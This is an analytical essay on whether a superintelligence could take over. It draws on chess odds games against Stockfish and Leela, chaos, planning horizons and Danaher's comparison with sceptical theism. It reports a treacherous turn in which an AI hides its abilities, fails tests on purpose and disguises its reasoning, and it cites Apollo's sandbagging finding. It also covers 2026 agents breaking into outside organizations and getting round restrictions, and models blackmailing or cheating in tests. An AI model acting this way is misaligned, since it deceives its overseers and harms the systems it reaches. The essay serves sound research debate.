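The chess comparison doesn't require an AI to be better than people at everything, though doubters sometimes ask for this. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to get through Black's defences. A human can easily see that it's a draw, while Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. Stockfish still beats everyone, because such positions are rare.

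A program's rare failures can become common when an opponent looks for them. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games of Go against one of the strongest programs in the world, without a computer's help during the games. He exploited a blind spot that researchers had found by training another program to search for it. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for Barak and Edelman's view that humans with AI assistance can compete with AI, although Pelrine could practise against the program for as long as he liked and faced no consequences for losing.

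### How much room there is above human skill

Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a good human player to play perfectly. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that such a player could hold even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, to a draw. AIXI's extra intelligence wouldn't help, because the human would make no mistakes for it to exploit.

Draughts is a complex game, but the best human player seems to have come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in four decades. In 1994 he drew all six games of a match with the program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw, and in 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A superintelligence could presumably have beaten Tinsley occasionally, but it probably would not have won any given game.

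Stockfish plays chess far better than any human. The highest rating a human has reached is 2882, while Stockfish's is around 3700. If those ratings are comparable, the highest-rated human would expect to score less than 1% of the available points against it.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls the gap between human skill and the best possible skill *headroom*. A task can have little headroom because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nothing could do it well. A forecast of takeover requires a lot of headroom in the tasks a takeover would involve, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, making money and inventing technology.

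The commenter who brought up AIXI thinks there is enormous room for improvement above human level. The comment compares humans in "the game of Real Life" to a four-year-old playing their third game of something. That is only an impression, but technology gives it some support. People keep inventing things that their grandparents couldn't have built, so their grandparents can't have been near the limit, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were.

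How far AI can surpass humans in one activity tells us little about how far it can surpass them in another. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim notes that superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can watch AlphaZero's games and mostly follow what it is doing. He leaves open whether intelligence is limited in this way everywhere or can grow until nobody understands it, and suspects the answer depends on the domain. For an AI takeover, the domains that matter most are those in which somebody is resisting. An AI could be centuries ahead of humans in materials science and only slightly better than a good politician at keeping a coalition together.

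### Pinball and the weather

Doubters have named obstacles that would limit any intelligence, such as chaos. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so reliable predictions soon become impossible.

AI Impacts uses pinball as its example. Each time the ball bounces off one of the round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. If you start with an error of e, then after n bounces it is roughly

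e × 5^n

Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre will be wrong by more than a centimetre after three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, delays an error that large by only nine bounces, to the twelfth.

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that no amount of intelligence can overcome the limits chaos places on prediction, because nothing can measure the world perfectly. Weather forecasts, for instance, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. AI Impacts adds that parts of the human brain seem to be chaotic over less than a second. If so, an AI couldn't manipulate someone by copying their brain into a computer and trying out messages until one worked.

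Unpredictability is a strong objection to one kind of takeover story. AI Impacts describes a version people tell in conversation, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. No planner could make that work, because the chain would depend on too many things that nobody can predict. Like the proof that nobody can break a one-time pad, this argument applies just as well to an opponent a thousand times cleverer than we are.

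Chaos rules out only plans that depend on predicting a chaotic system far ahead, and capable people already avoid those. An expert pinball player keeps the ball under control and away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably, instead of calculating twelve bounces ahead. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could outplay people in this way, or by reacting faster. Humans can't forecast next month's weather, so they build roofs and store food. Chaos hasn't stopped people from founding empires, so it can't be enough on its own to stop an AI.

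People can also steer something without predicting it far ahead. Nobody can say where a broom balanced on a fingertip will be in a minute, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Some commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* go further and say that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, since a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later.

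Others replied that an agent has to keep steering a chaotic system, because it soon loses control if it loses contact. They added that someone else who is also steering can cancel a small push with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. This seems right, and it matters for an AI trying to stay hidden, because a plan that needs constant correction leaves many more traces than one clever remark and gives attentive people many more chances to interfere.

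AI Impacts makes modest claims for its argument, because it is hard to prove that a large, messy system is chaotic, and people can often redesign a chaotic system to make it more predictable. Chaos is therefore a good reason to reject scenarios in which everything follows from one tiny event, but it only weakly supports expecting people to win.

### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman use the same idea to make a bolder claim. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and some parts of science. These jobs produce something others can evaluate soon after it is finished. The strategy of a company or a country takes years to play out and depends on many unpredictable people, so they expect extra intelligence to add less as the horizon gets longer. In their example, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with a firm run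 entirely by AI.

They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Mayors scored 0.6 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if quick and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

The Swedish data are weaker evidence than they look. They show who gets these jobs, which for mayors depends on winning votes, rather than who would do them best. Chief executives' scores in the same data rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, which is about the same as lawyers and judges. Running a larger firm presumably means planning further ahead and managing more people, so if Barak and Edelman's claim were right, we would expect the opposite.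 All the scores also come from within the human range, so they provide little evidence about anything far outside it.

AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have a valid point but draw too strong a conclusion from it. Working out which rules of thumb to use in an unpredictable world is itself difficult, so the best possible leader might still be very intelligent. If extra intelligence helps a leader only a little, firms may reasonably give up some of it for charisma, which would also explain the Swedish scores. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

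One reader of the essay objected that scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, about twenty years before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. An AI that could do research like Hamilton's would have learned something about planning over decades. Another reader said that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman have to show that every long-range strategy fails. That standard is too strict, since their claim is about what is likely, but a general tendency towards diminishing returns can still have exceptions.

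A takeover might not need a brilliant ten-year plan. If neither AIs nor humans can plan well over ten years, the outcome will depend more on skills that produce results sooner, which are the skills at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best. They would reply that humans will have AIs with the same skills on their side, so the argument again depends on whether those AIs would be loyal.

### Moves that are not on the board

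Proponents often say that being cleverer is an even bigger advantage in the real world than in chess, because the real world offers more kinds of move. Someone who badly needed a high score at pinball could pay a professional to play, hold a magnet under the glass or open the back of the machine. No theorem about bouncing balls covers these options. Similarly, a limit on how well an AI can persuade people wouldn't matter much if the AI could bribe them.

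A larger set of moves gives a good planner more to find, but it also gives the defenders moves that no chess player has. A novice who is losing to Stockfish can't win by pulling out the plug, but people who are losing to an AI might. They can also change the rules during the game, for example by making it illegal to sell computing power to unidentified customers. So we can't tell which side has the advantage from the number of possible moves alone. It depends on which moves each side has the resources to make and how soon the other side notices them.

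### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three outside organizations during security tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into another company (WTOP News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). The developers had not meant the models to reach any of these systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported that by October, Google and Meta had acknowledged similar incidents, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have affected them.

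In these cases, AIs really did get somewhere by routes their developers hadn't foreseen, which counts against anyone who is sure that a well-run company would have thought of everything. However, the cases are less like a grandmaster's unexpected move than they might seem. Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, though, did work around restrictions. And if people can lose only by making mistakes, as in chess, it isn't very reassuring that human mistakes caused the other incidents.

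The incidents provide little evidence that AIs want control. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who said that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognized that it was on the real internet, while an older one carried on. Still, a system that doesn't want control can do damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

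Mukashi expected an AI to set off an alarm before it got very far. People did discover all of these incidents, and the companies then started looking for others, but the known cases exclude any that went undetected. Detection was also slow. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and neither the company nor the organizations noticed them before the July review. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, as saying that "we actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is".

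The break-in went unnoticed for three months, which is a long time, but the agents weren't trying to keep anything they had gained. An AI attempting a takeover would have to keep its gains while people searched for it, repaired their systems and switched machines off. The agents in these tests never faced that kind of resistance, so their success in breaking in is very weak evidence about whether a takeover is feasible.

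## Chess games in which the engine starts with missing pieces

Because an AI would start with few resources, a forecast of takeover depends on how far skill can make up for the lack of them. Chess players have long tested something similar in *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. At queen odds, for example, that player starts without a queen. The rules stay the same, so the results show how large a material disadvantage a given amount of extra skill can overcome, at least in chess.

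Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 a blogger who writes as titotal played odds games against Stockfish 14 and described them in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. He put his own rating at about 1,100 and the engine's at 3,549. By the Elo formula, he had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game, and he thought the real chance was lower.

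He played ten games in which Stockfish started without its queen and lost only one, after blundering his own queen. He played cautiously and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He started with 30% more material than Stockfish, but if both sides lose their knights and bishops, that lead grows to 50% (27 points to 18). Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces to attack with.

With two bishops missing, Stockfish won two games out of four. With a rook missing, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew one. He needed about 30 more games to get his first win, a success rate of about 2%. He explained that a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so he was playing the opening on almost equal terms and had lost most of his lead by the time his extra rook mattered. He also lost the few games he played with Stockfish missing a knight.

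Titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and saw no point in discussing the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Titotal replied that by the same reasoning Stockfish should obviously beat him even without its queen, but it didn't. He concluded that there is always some level of disadvantage that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that people working with a weaker AI they could control might defeat a much smarter one that had gone rogue.

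This is a good answer to Miles's version of the chess reply, which doesn't account for what each side starts with. It gives little indication of how large a disadvantage would stop an AI, as titotal acknowledged. He thought humans would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, because generals have won battles while badly outnumbered.

Titotal's success surprised at least one commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, who had given him a 1% chance of winning when the engine started without its queen and 0.2% when it started without its two bishops. The commenter had imagined titotal playing his normal game, and had forgotten that a person can change strategy to suit the handicap.

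### An engine that expects perfect replies

Two other commenters, lc and gwern, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It searches for the move that works best against the best possible reply, and does not adjust its play for an opponent rated 1,100. A grandmaster in the same position would complicate the game to give the amateur more chances to make mistakes. Gwern therefore thought that titotal's results were only a lower bound on how well a strong player could do without a queen.

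Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Stockfish is a queen down and has two moves to choose from. The first delays its defeat by 20 moves, but a careful amateur will still win 95% of the time. The second loses immediately if the amateur finds one surprising reply, but the amateur will miss it 60% of the time, and Stockfish will then win. An engine designed to assume perfect replies will choose the first move and have a 5% chance of winning, while one with an accurate model of its opponent would choose the second and have a 60% chance.

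Another commenter had seen the problem in endgames. When Stockfish is losing, it often runs its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which makes the game easier to win because the king can't help the defence. Strong human players do better. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once gave up his queen in every game of a series on Chess.com and still reached a rating of 2,500 there. Giving up the queen is a little easier than starting without it, since the player usually gets something in return.

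Gwern's second objection was that Stockfish's developers had tuned it for ordinary chess, where both sides start with a queen. Stockfish was playing an unfamiliar game, while titotal could play more or less as usual.

Titotal's own figures suggest that Stockfish played badly without its queen. He calculated that someone would need a rating of about 3,900 to do as well against Stockfish in even games as he did at queen odds, so the missing queen was worth about 2,800 points to him. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 when that player is rated 1,800, 300 at 1,100, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds, who soon lose pieces by mistake anyway. If a knight is worth 300 points to someone like titotal, a queen should be worth far less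 than 2,800. Elo estimates are unreliable across such a large gap, but Stockfish's unsuitable style probably explains much of the difference.

Lc suggested building a better opponent. Developers could use records of online games to predict which moves players of a given rating tend to make, and have the engine choose the moves that work best against them.

### Leela learns to play without a piece

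Volunteers soon built something close to this. Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that uses the same method as AlphaZero, with a neural network to judge positions. In November 2023, Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced that a version that starts without a knight was available on Lichess, a free chess website. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, for the first year the project's odds bots were the ordinary engine with a setting called *contempt*, which makes it treat its opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported that an early version without a queen performed at a Lichess rating of about 1,800 in games of moderate length. Lichess ratings run well above official ones, so a good club player could expect to beat it.

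In 2024 the volunteers began training networks specifically for odds games, using knight-odds games between the existing bot and an engine that imitated strong human players. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* on an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and ten seconds added per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result against grandmasters at these odds and this speed was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten over three matches.

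The new training addressed both of gwern's objections, since it gave the network experience of missing pieces and of human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were removed, and sometimes played as if a missing bishop were still on the board.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested the expectation of perfect replies more directly. Leela searches by examining possible positions one after another. The longer the usual search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, until it is in effect planning against a nearly perfect player. Joshi changed the search so that after a small number of positions it stops refining the opponent's replies and keeps the same mixture of good and bad ones. Leela's own moves still get the full search. Both versions then gave queen odds to the same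 opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with the usual search | Games won with the changed search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, more calculation eventually made Leela worse at winning from a bad position, because Leela stopped playing moves that a perfect opponent would refute. More calculation kept helping when Leela used the changed search. Joshi reports that the bots gained about 150 Elo points against humans online after switching to it.

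This supports lc and gwern. A planner that is behind gains a lot from knowing which mistakes its opponents tend to make, and a very strong planner without that knowledge can do surprisingly badly. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Brunetti asked why one losing move was better than another. Kaufman answered that even a grandmaster might miss the brilliant checkmate that refuted the better move, whereas the other move simply gave up a rook. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler has also observed that an odds-giver often has to sacrifice a few more pawns to keep the game tense enough to win.

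### Grandmasters with an extra piece

The bots did best against strong players in *blitz*, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games at knight odds and lost 8.5 to 0.5. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at the same odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost 9.5 to 4.5. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose. In *bullet*, with about a minute per player, he only drew a match against Leela playing without its queen.

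Slower games were harder for Leela. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played it in eight long games at knight odds that same January. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to a report by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in a post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

Nineteen players met at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 for a slower and stricter test, which Kaufman described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Players won prize money for wins and draws, and the organizers watched for cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played as many as 12 opponents at once from Kaufman's home computer. It played 31 games without a rook against players with an average official rating of 2,166, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. A player rated about 2,320 would be expected to get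 the same score against them in even games.

Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match a strong engine's. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Most of the losers made no obvious blunder. They overlooked something in a complicated position, often when short of time, and Leela gradually reduced their lead.

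By 6 December the odds bots had played over a million games, and the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a human needed close to international-master strength to break even in blitz against a bot that started without its queen. Kaufman thought no one would have imagined this two years earlier.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the player without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes per player. Kaufman then added an extra second per move. After several more days the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20 to 14, although he had lost more games than he won on his first day. The next best challenger lost by 25 to 32. In March Kaufman announced another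 challenge, in which Leela would start without either knight, and predicted that only someone among the world's strongest blitz players was likely to win it.

### What a missing piece is worth

Leela Chess Zero estimated in 2024 that each extra point of missing material lowers the bot's performance by about 70 Elo points. Its piece values for the opening position differ slightly from the beginner's: a knight is worth 3, a rook 4.6, two bishops together 7 and a queen 9. Two bishops are therefore worth 2.4 points more than a rook, compared with 1 point more on the beginner's scale, which helps explain why titotal did so much better against two missing bishops than against a missing rook. Leela also performs about 100 Elo points better as White, because White moves first.

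At that rate, Leela should perform about 420 Elo points worse without its queen than without a knight. In March 2025, after the change to the search, a commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quoted Kaufman's new estimates of the Lichess rating a human needed to break even in slightly slower blitz: 3,200 at knight odds, 3,050 at rook odds and 2,550 at queen odds. The gap between knight and queen odds was now 650 points, more than 50% larger than the earlier figure. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, had a Lichess rating of 3,131, so on this estimate he would lose a match at knight odds.

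More time to think can help a human player more than an extra rook. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at about 2,900 in blitz against some of the world's best players, compared with about 2,320 in slower games in Jerusalem. Kaufman put the difference at about 600 Elo points, or between five and nine points of material, depending on which of his project's figures is used. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman guessed that knight odds would be about fair for Nakamura with ten minutes each plus five seconds a move.

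How much extra material makes up for a gap in skill therefore depends on how well the stronger side exploits mistakes, how much time the weaker side has, and how well the weaker side can use its advantage. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen. If people are similarly bad at using their advantages against a superintelligence, counting soldiers and factories will overstate how safe they are. But if they notice the danger early and have time to think, the same resources will help them more.

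### How much the bots' record proves

Most of the bots' games took place online, and the results probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela moves fast, so its opponents often do too, even when they have plenty of time. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch. One user played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for players near that user's rating.

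The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, and its results may understate Leela's strength. Most of the players at rook odds were 12 to 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. But 31 games is a small sample, and the event's report and most of the other figures come from people who run the bots.

Leela's developers also prepared it extensively for these games. They trained networks for particular missing pieces, revised the openings and adjusted the search as results came in. An AI attempting a takeover could study human mistakes in other settings, but it couldn't fail at thousands of takeovers and have its developers improve it after each one. But the humans in these games could also practise, as Xiong did.

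### Winning from a lost position

A perfect player with an extra queen would beat Leela every time, so Leela's position is lost before the first move, yet it still beats most people in blitz. Superior skill can therefore rescue a lost position if the opponent doesn't play well enough to win it, though it can't in the twenty-stone game of Go. A doubter who argues that an AI would start from a hopeless position must also argue that the people defending against it would make few serious mistakes. The scores from Jerusalem suggest that even a very small number of mistakes can be enough to lose the advantage.

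Proponents can fairly point out that people, including chess experts, underestimated how well an engine could play without a piece. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". Someone who had taken titotal's nine results out of ten as the limit of skill would have been badly wrong within two years, because they would have judged what any planner could achieve by the performance of one strong planner that wasn't designed for the task.

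But the reader who gave titotal a 1% chance made the opposite mistake, and the bots' later success doesn't make Miles right that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. With a large enough material advantage, even a near-beginner can beat Leela. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, but knew some strategy from books. This reader lost several times at queen odds and gave up, then tried again with Leela missing both bishops and both knights, and won within about ten games. By the end, Leela had so few pieces left that the reader could check every possible reply before moving.

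## What the appeal to an unforeseeable strategist commits its users to

Leela's opponents could see that it found moves they had missed. Nobody can yet watch a superintelligence do this, so anyone who makes the chess reply asks doubters to allow for moves that no person can name. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar request, and about what else people must accept if they grant it. The legal scholar John Danaher applied that debate to AI in his 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*.

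### Suffering that seems pointless

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe asked readers to imagine a forest fire that traps a fawn and burns it badly. The fawn lies in agony for several days before it dies, and no human being ever learns of it. Rowe's argument against God's existence runs roughly as follows:

1. Some suffering isn't necessary for any greater good.
2. An all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God would have prevented such suffering.
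3. So there is no such God.

Rowe uses the fawn to support the claim that some suffering is pointless. He could think of no greater good that required the fawn's agony, and he inferred that there probably isn't one.

*Sceptical theists* believe in God but reject this inference, because they are sceptical about how much humans know of good and evil. In the philosopher Michael Bergmann's version, as Danaher summarizes it, we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know about, and the connections between them, are representative of all there are. God might therefore have a reason we don't know about. Wykstra's CORNEA condition, which picks out bad inferences from "we see none" to "there is none", is part of the same defence.

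Critics reply that this scepticism is hard to contain. According to Lovering, every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or wouldn't do, so sceptical theists undermine their own side's arguments too. Wielenberg argues that sceptical theists can't tell whether God is lying to them. Others say that their view implies moral paralysis. In Danaher's illustration, someone walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Nearly everyone would say that the walker should help, but a sceptical theist has to admit that, for all anyone knows, the suffering serves some greater good. Sceptical theists deny that their view has these consequences, and Danaher takes no side on whether they are right.

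### Good behaviour in tests

Danaher compared sceptical theism with an argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some critics of Bostrom had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed, simulated environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom answered with the *treacherous turn*. A clever AI with hostile goals would behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour would get it released. It might also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable, or let people shut it down if it expected them to build a similar AI with similar goals. If programmers tried to watch its internal workings, it might notice and disguise its thinking.

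Bostrom wants to block the inference from "this AI has behaved well in every test" to "this AI is safe". Danaher's paper is about that inference. He doesn't discuss whether people could foresee a path to takeover, so his criticisms don't automatically apply to the chess reply.

Danaher drew two opposite arguments from the comparison. One is a *reductio*, which rejects an idea because it leads to something absurd. If a capable AI would hide its abilities, some existing system might already be doing so. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that had won a television quiz. Suspecting them seems absurd, because engineers have always relied on testing and it has mostly served them well. Danaher also saw the treacherous turn as a restricted version of David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises give us any reason to expect another one. That doubt is hard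 to refute, but people are right to ignore it when they make plans. Anyone who accepts the reductio should drop or revise the treacherous turn and carry on with careful testing, though they can still worry about AI for other reasons.

The opposite argument is that Bostrom's reasoning supports an even stronger conclusion than his own. If he is right, nobody can trust the good behaviour of any sufficiently advanced AI, because even the benefits it seems to bring might be part of a longer plan. People should then shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn.

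Danaher acknowledged several differences between the two debates. God is supposed to be as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, but a superintelligence needn't be. Belief in God affects nearly everything else a theist believes about the world, while suspicion of AI affects only how people deal with AIs. Sceptical theists reject an inference from apparent evil, whereas Bostrom rejects one from apparent goodness. Lastly, if God created everything, then everything people observe is some evidence of God's intentions, but they observe a boxed AI only in an artificial setting. Danaher thought this last difference favoured the a fortiori argument, because it makes scepticism more reasonable about an AI than about God.

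Without choosing between the two arguments, he concluded that people who debate superintelligence need to agree on a standard for claims about what it could do, because a merely possible scenario can carry enormous weight once somebody attributes it to a superintelligence.

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the reductio. Hume's doubt applies equally to every inference from experience, but Bostrom distrusts a specific kind of test because the AI gains something by passing it. Someone who fully accepts induction can still see that a spotless restaurant kitchen is weaker evidence of good hygiene if the inspector phoned ahead.

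Suppose that an AI is as likely to be safe as not, and that a safe one always passes a test. If a dangerous AI would pass 10% of the time, passing raises the probability that the AI is safe from 50% to about 91%. If a dangerous AI would pass 95% of the time, passing raises it only to about 51%. In Pollock's terms, the possibility of a treacherous turn undercuts the test result. It gives no new reason to think the AI is dangerous, so the a fortiori argument also goes too far unless there are other grounds for expecting hostile goals.

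It was silly to suspect Watson because it plainly couldn't plan a deception, but some later systems can. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, gave several models an arithmetic test and let them read a document implying that they would lose their arithmetic ability if they scored high. Some of them, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then did worse on purpose. Apollo detected this by comparing their scores with those from tests in which the models had a reason to do well. So deliberate failure is no longer outlandish, but testers can sometimes catch it, at least in models of that ability.

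### How far the comparison extends to chess

The chess reply resembles sceptical theism more closely than the treacherous turn does. Rowe looked for a reason that could justify the fawn's suffering, and mukashi looked for a path to extinction. Neither found one, and each took this as a sign that none existed. Their opponents both replied that a much greater intelligence may know of possibilities that humans don't.

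But theists have a reply that proponents of AI risk lack. If a perfectly good and all-powerful God exists, no suffering is pointless, so someone with good grounds for believing in God can infer that the fawn's suffering had a purpose. Rowe thought this was the theist's best reply. Someone who is certain that people will build a superintelligence can't similarly infer that a path to takeover exists, because the superintelligence might have no way to win.

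Proponents can point to a record of stronger planners finding what weaker ones missed in chess, Go and cryptography. Sceptical theists don't claim to have a similar record of God's hidden reasons later coming to light.

Lovering's objection to sceptical theism applies to this argument better than other critics' objections do. If proponents tell a doubter that human judgment about a superintelligence's options is worthless, they have to explain why their own judgment that it would find a winning option is worth anything. To answer, they have to show that people can know little about the AI's moves and still have grounds for predicting the result.

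### Unforeseen obstacles and defences

A doubter can accept that people won't foresee the attacker's moves and add that they probably won't foresee all the obstacles it will meet, either. Strong attackers have often met obstacles that nobody on their side expected. In August 1941, seven weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the German chief of staff Franz Halder wrote in his diary that his planners had reckoned with about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

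The proponent's best answer is that surprises help a skilled agent more than they hurt it, because the agent can see some of the obstacles that people miss and choose a plan that avoids them. Suppose that an AI has 20 possible plans, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being workable, given all the facts that people don't know. An AI that chooses blindly succeeds 5% of the time. One that can see which plans work, like the engine choosing among 30 replies, fails only when none of them does, so it succeeds about 64% of the time. Both AIs face the same number of hidden obstacles, so skill makes success more likely and doesn't just make the winning plan stranger.

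How much more likely success becomes depends on numbers that the chess reply doesn't include. If each plan has a 0.1% chance of being workable, perfect foresight raises the AI's chance of success only to about 2%. That is almost twenty times its chance without foresight, but a doubter could accept a 2% risk. Foresight also helps the AI less if the defenders have it too. Suppose each plan again has a 5% chance of being workable, but people have their own AIs that would block nine out of ten workable plans. Even if the attacking AI knows exactly which plans the defenders would miss, its chance of success falls from 64% to about 10%.

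Some obstacles also stay hidden from everyone on the attacking side, as the extra Soviet divisions did. An AI might be better than Halder's staff at estimating how much it didn't know, but it can't plan around a particular obstacle it has no information about.

### Unforeseeable aims

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". If so, the forecast that it will get what it wants isn't enough to predict what will happen to people.

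Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could fill one book with stories in which this comes true and another with stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the chances about even. The outcome is so narrow that it won't happen unless powerful forces steer towards it. They think a future that is good for humans is similarly narrow. Most directions in which an AI could steer aren't good for people, and current methods give people very little ability to choose the direction.

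This is the right kind of answer, since it gives a reason to expect harm without having to know the AI's goals. But the whale example makes the case look easier than it is. "Exactly eight purple whales" is a narrow outcome on any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities, while "humans keep control" covers an enormous variety of futures, and there is no agreed way to measure what share of the possibilities they make up. AI companies also work hard to make their systems do what people want, whereas nobody is trying to produce purple whales. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the companies' efforts will fail.

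Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize dispute that claim. They argue that training shapes an AI's motives much more precisely than evolution shaped ours, because training adjusts every connection in the AI's network, while evolution works only through genes. They compare training to upbringing. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. A critic of their essay replied that developers have little fine control, because they choose a few simple measures of success and see what works. People can therefore investigate an AI's aims, and an appeal to its superior intelligence doesn't settle what those aims will be.

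Proponents also say that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and avoid being switched off. This is a prediction about its moves, so proponents who make it accept that people can foresee some of what a superintelligence would do. They cannot then fairly dismiss a doubter's specific prediction, such as that a certain plan would set off an alarm, merely because a superintelligence is unpredictable.

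### The charge that nothing could refute it

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and his fellow founders of Mechanize direct the charge of unfalsifiability at the claim that AIs built with current methods will have alien motives, rather than at the chess reply. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand that the two produce a hostile superintelligence, but they say that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

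Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they fit human-like motives better than alien ones. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They accept that an AI could be pretending to be friendly, but a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could also be planning to poison everyone, and they argue that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's approach to theology because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist.

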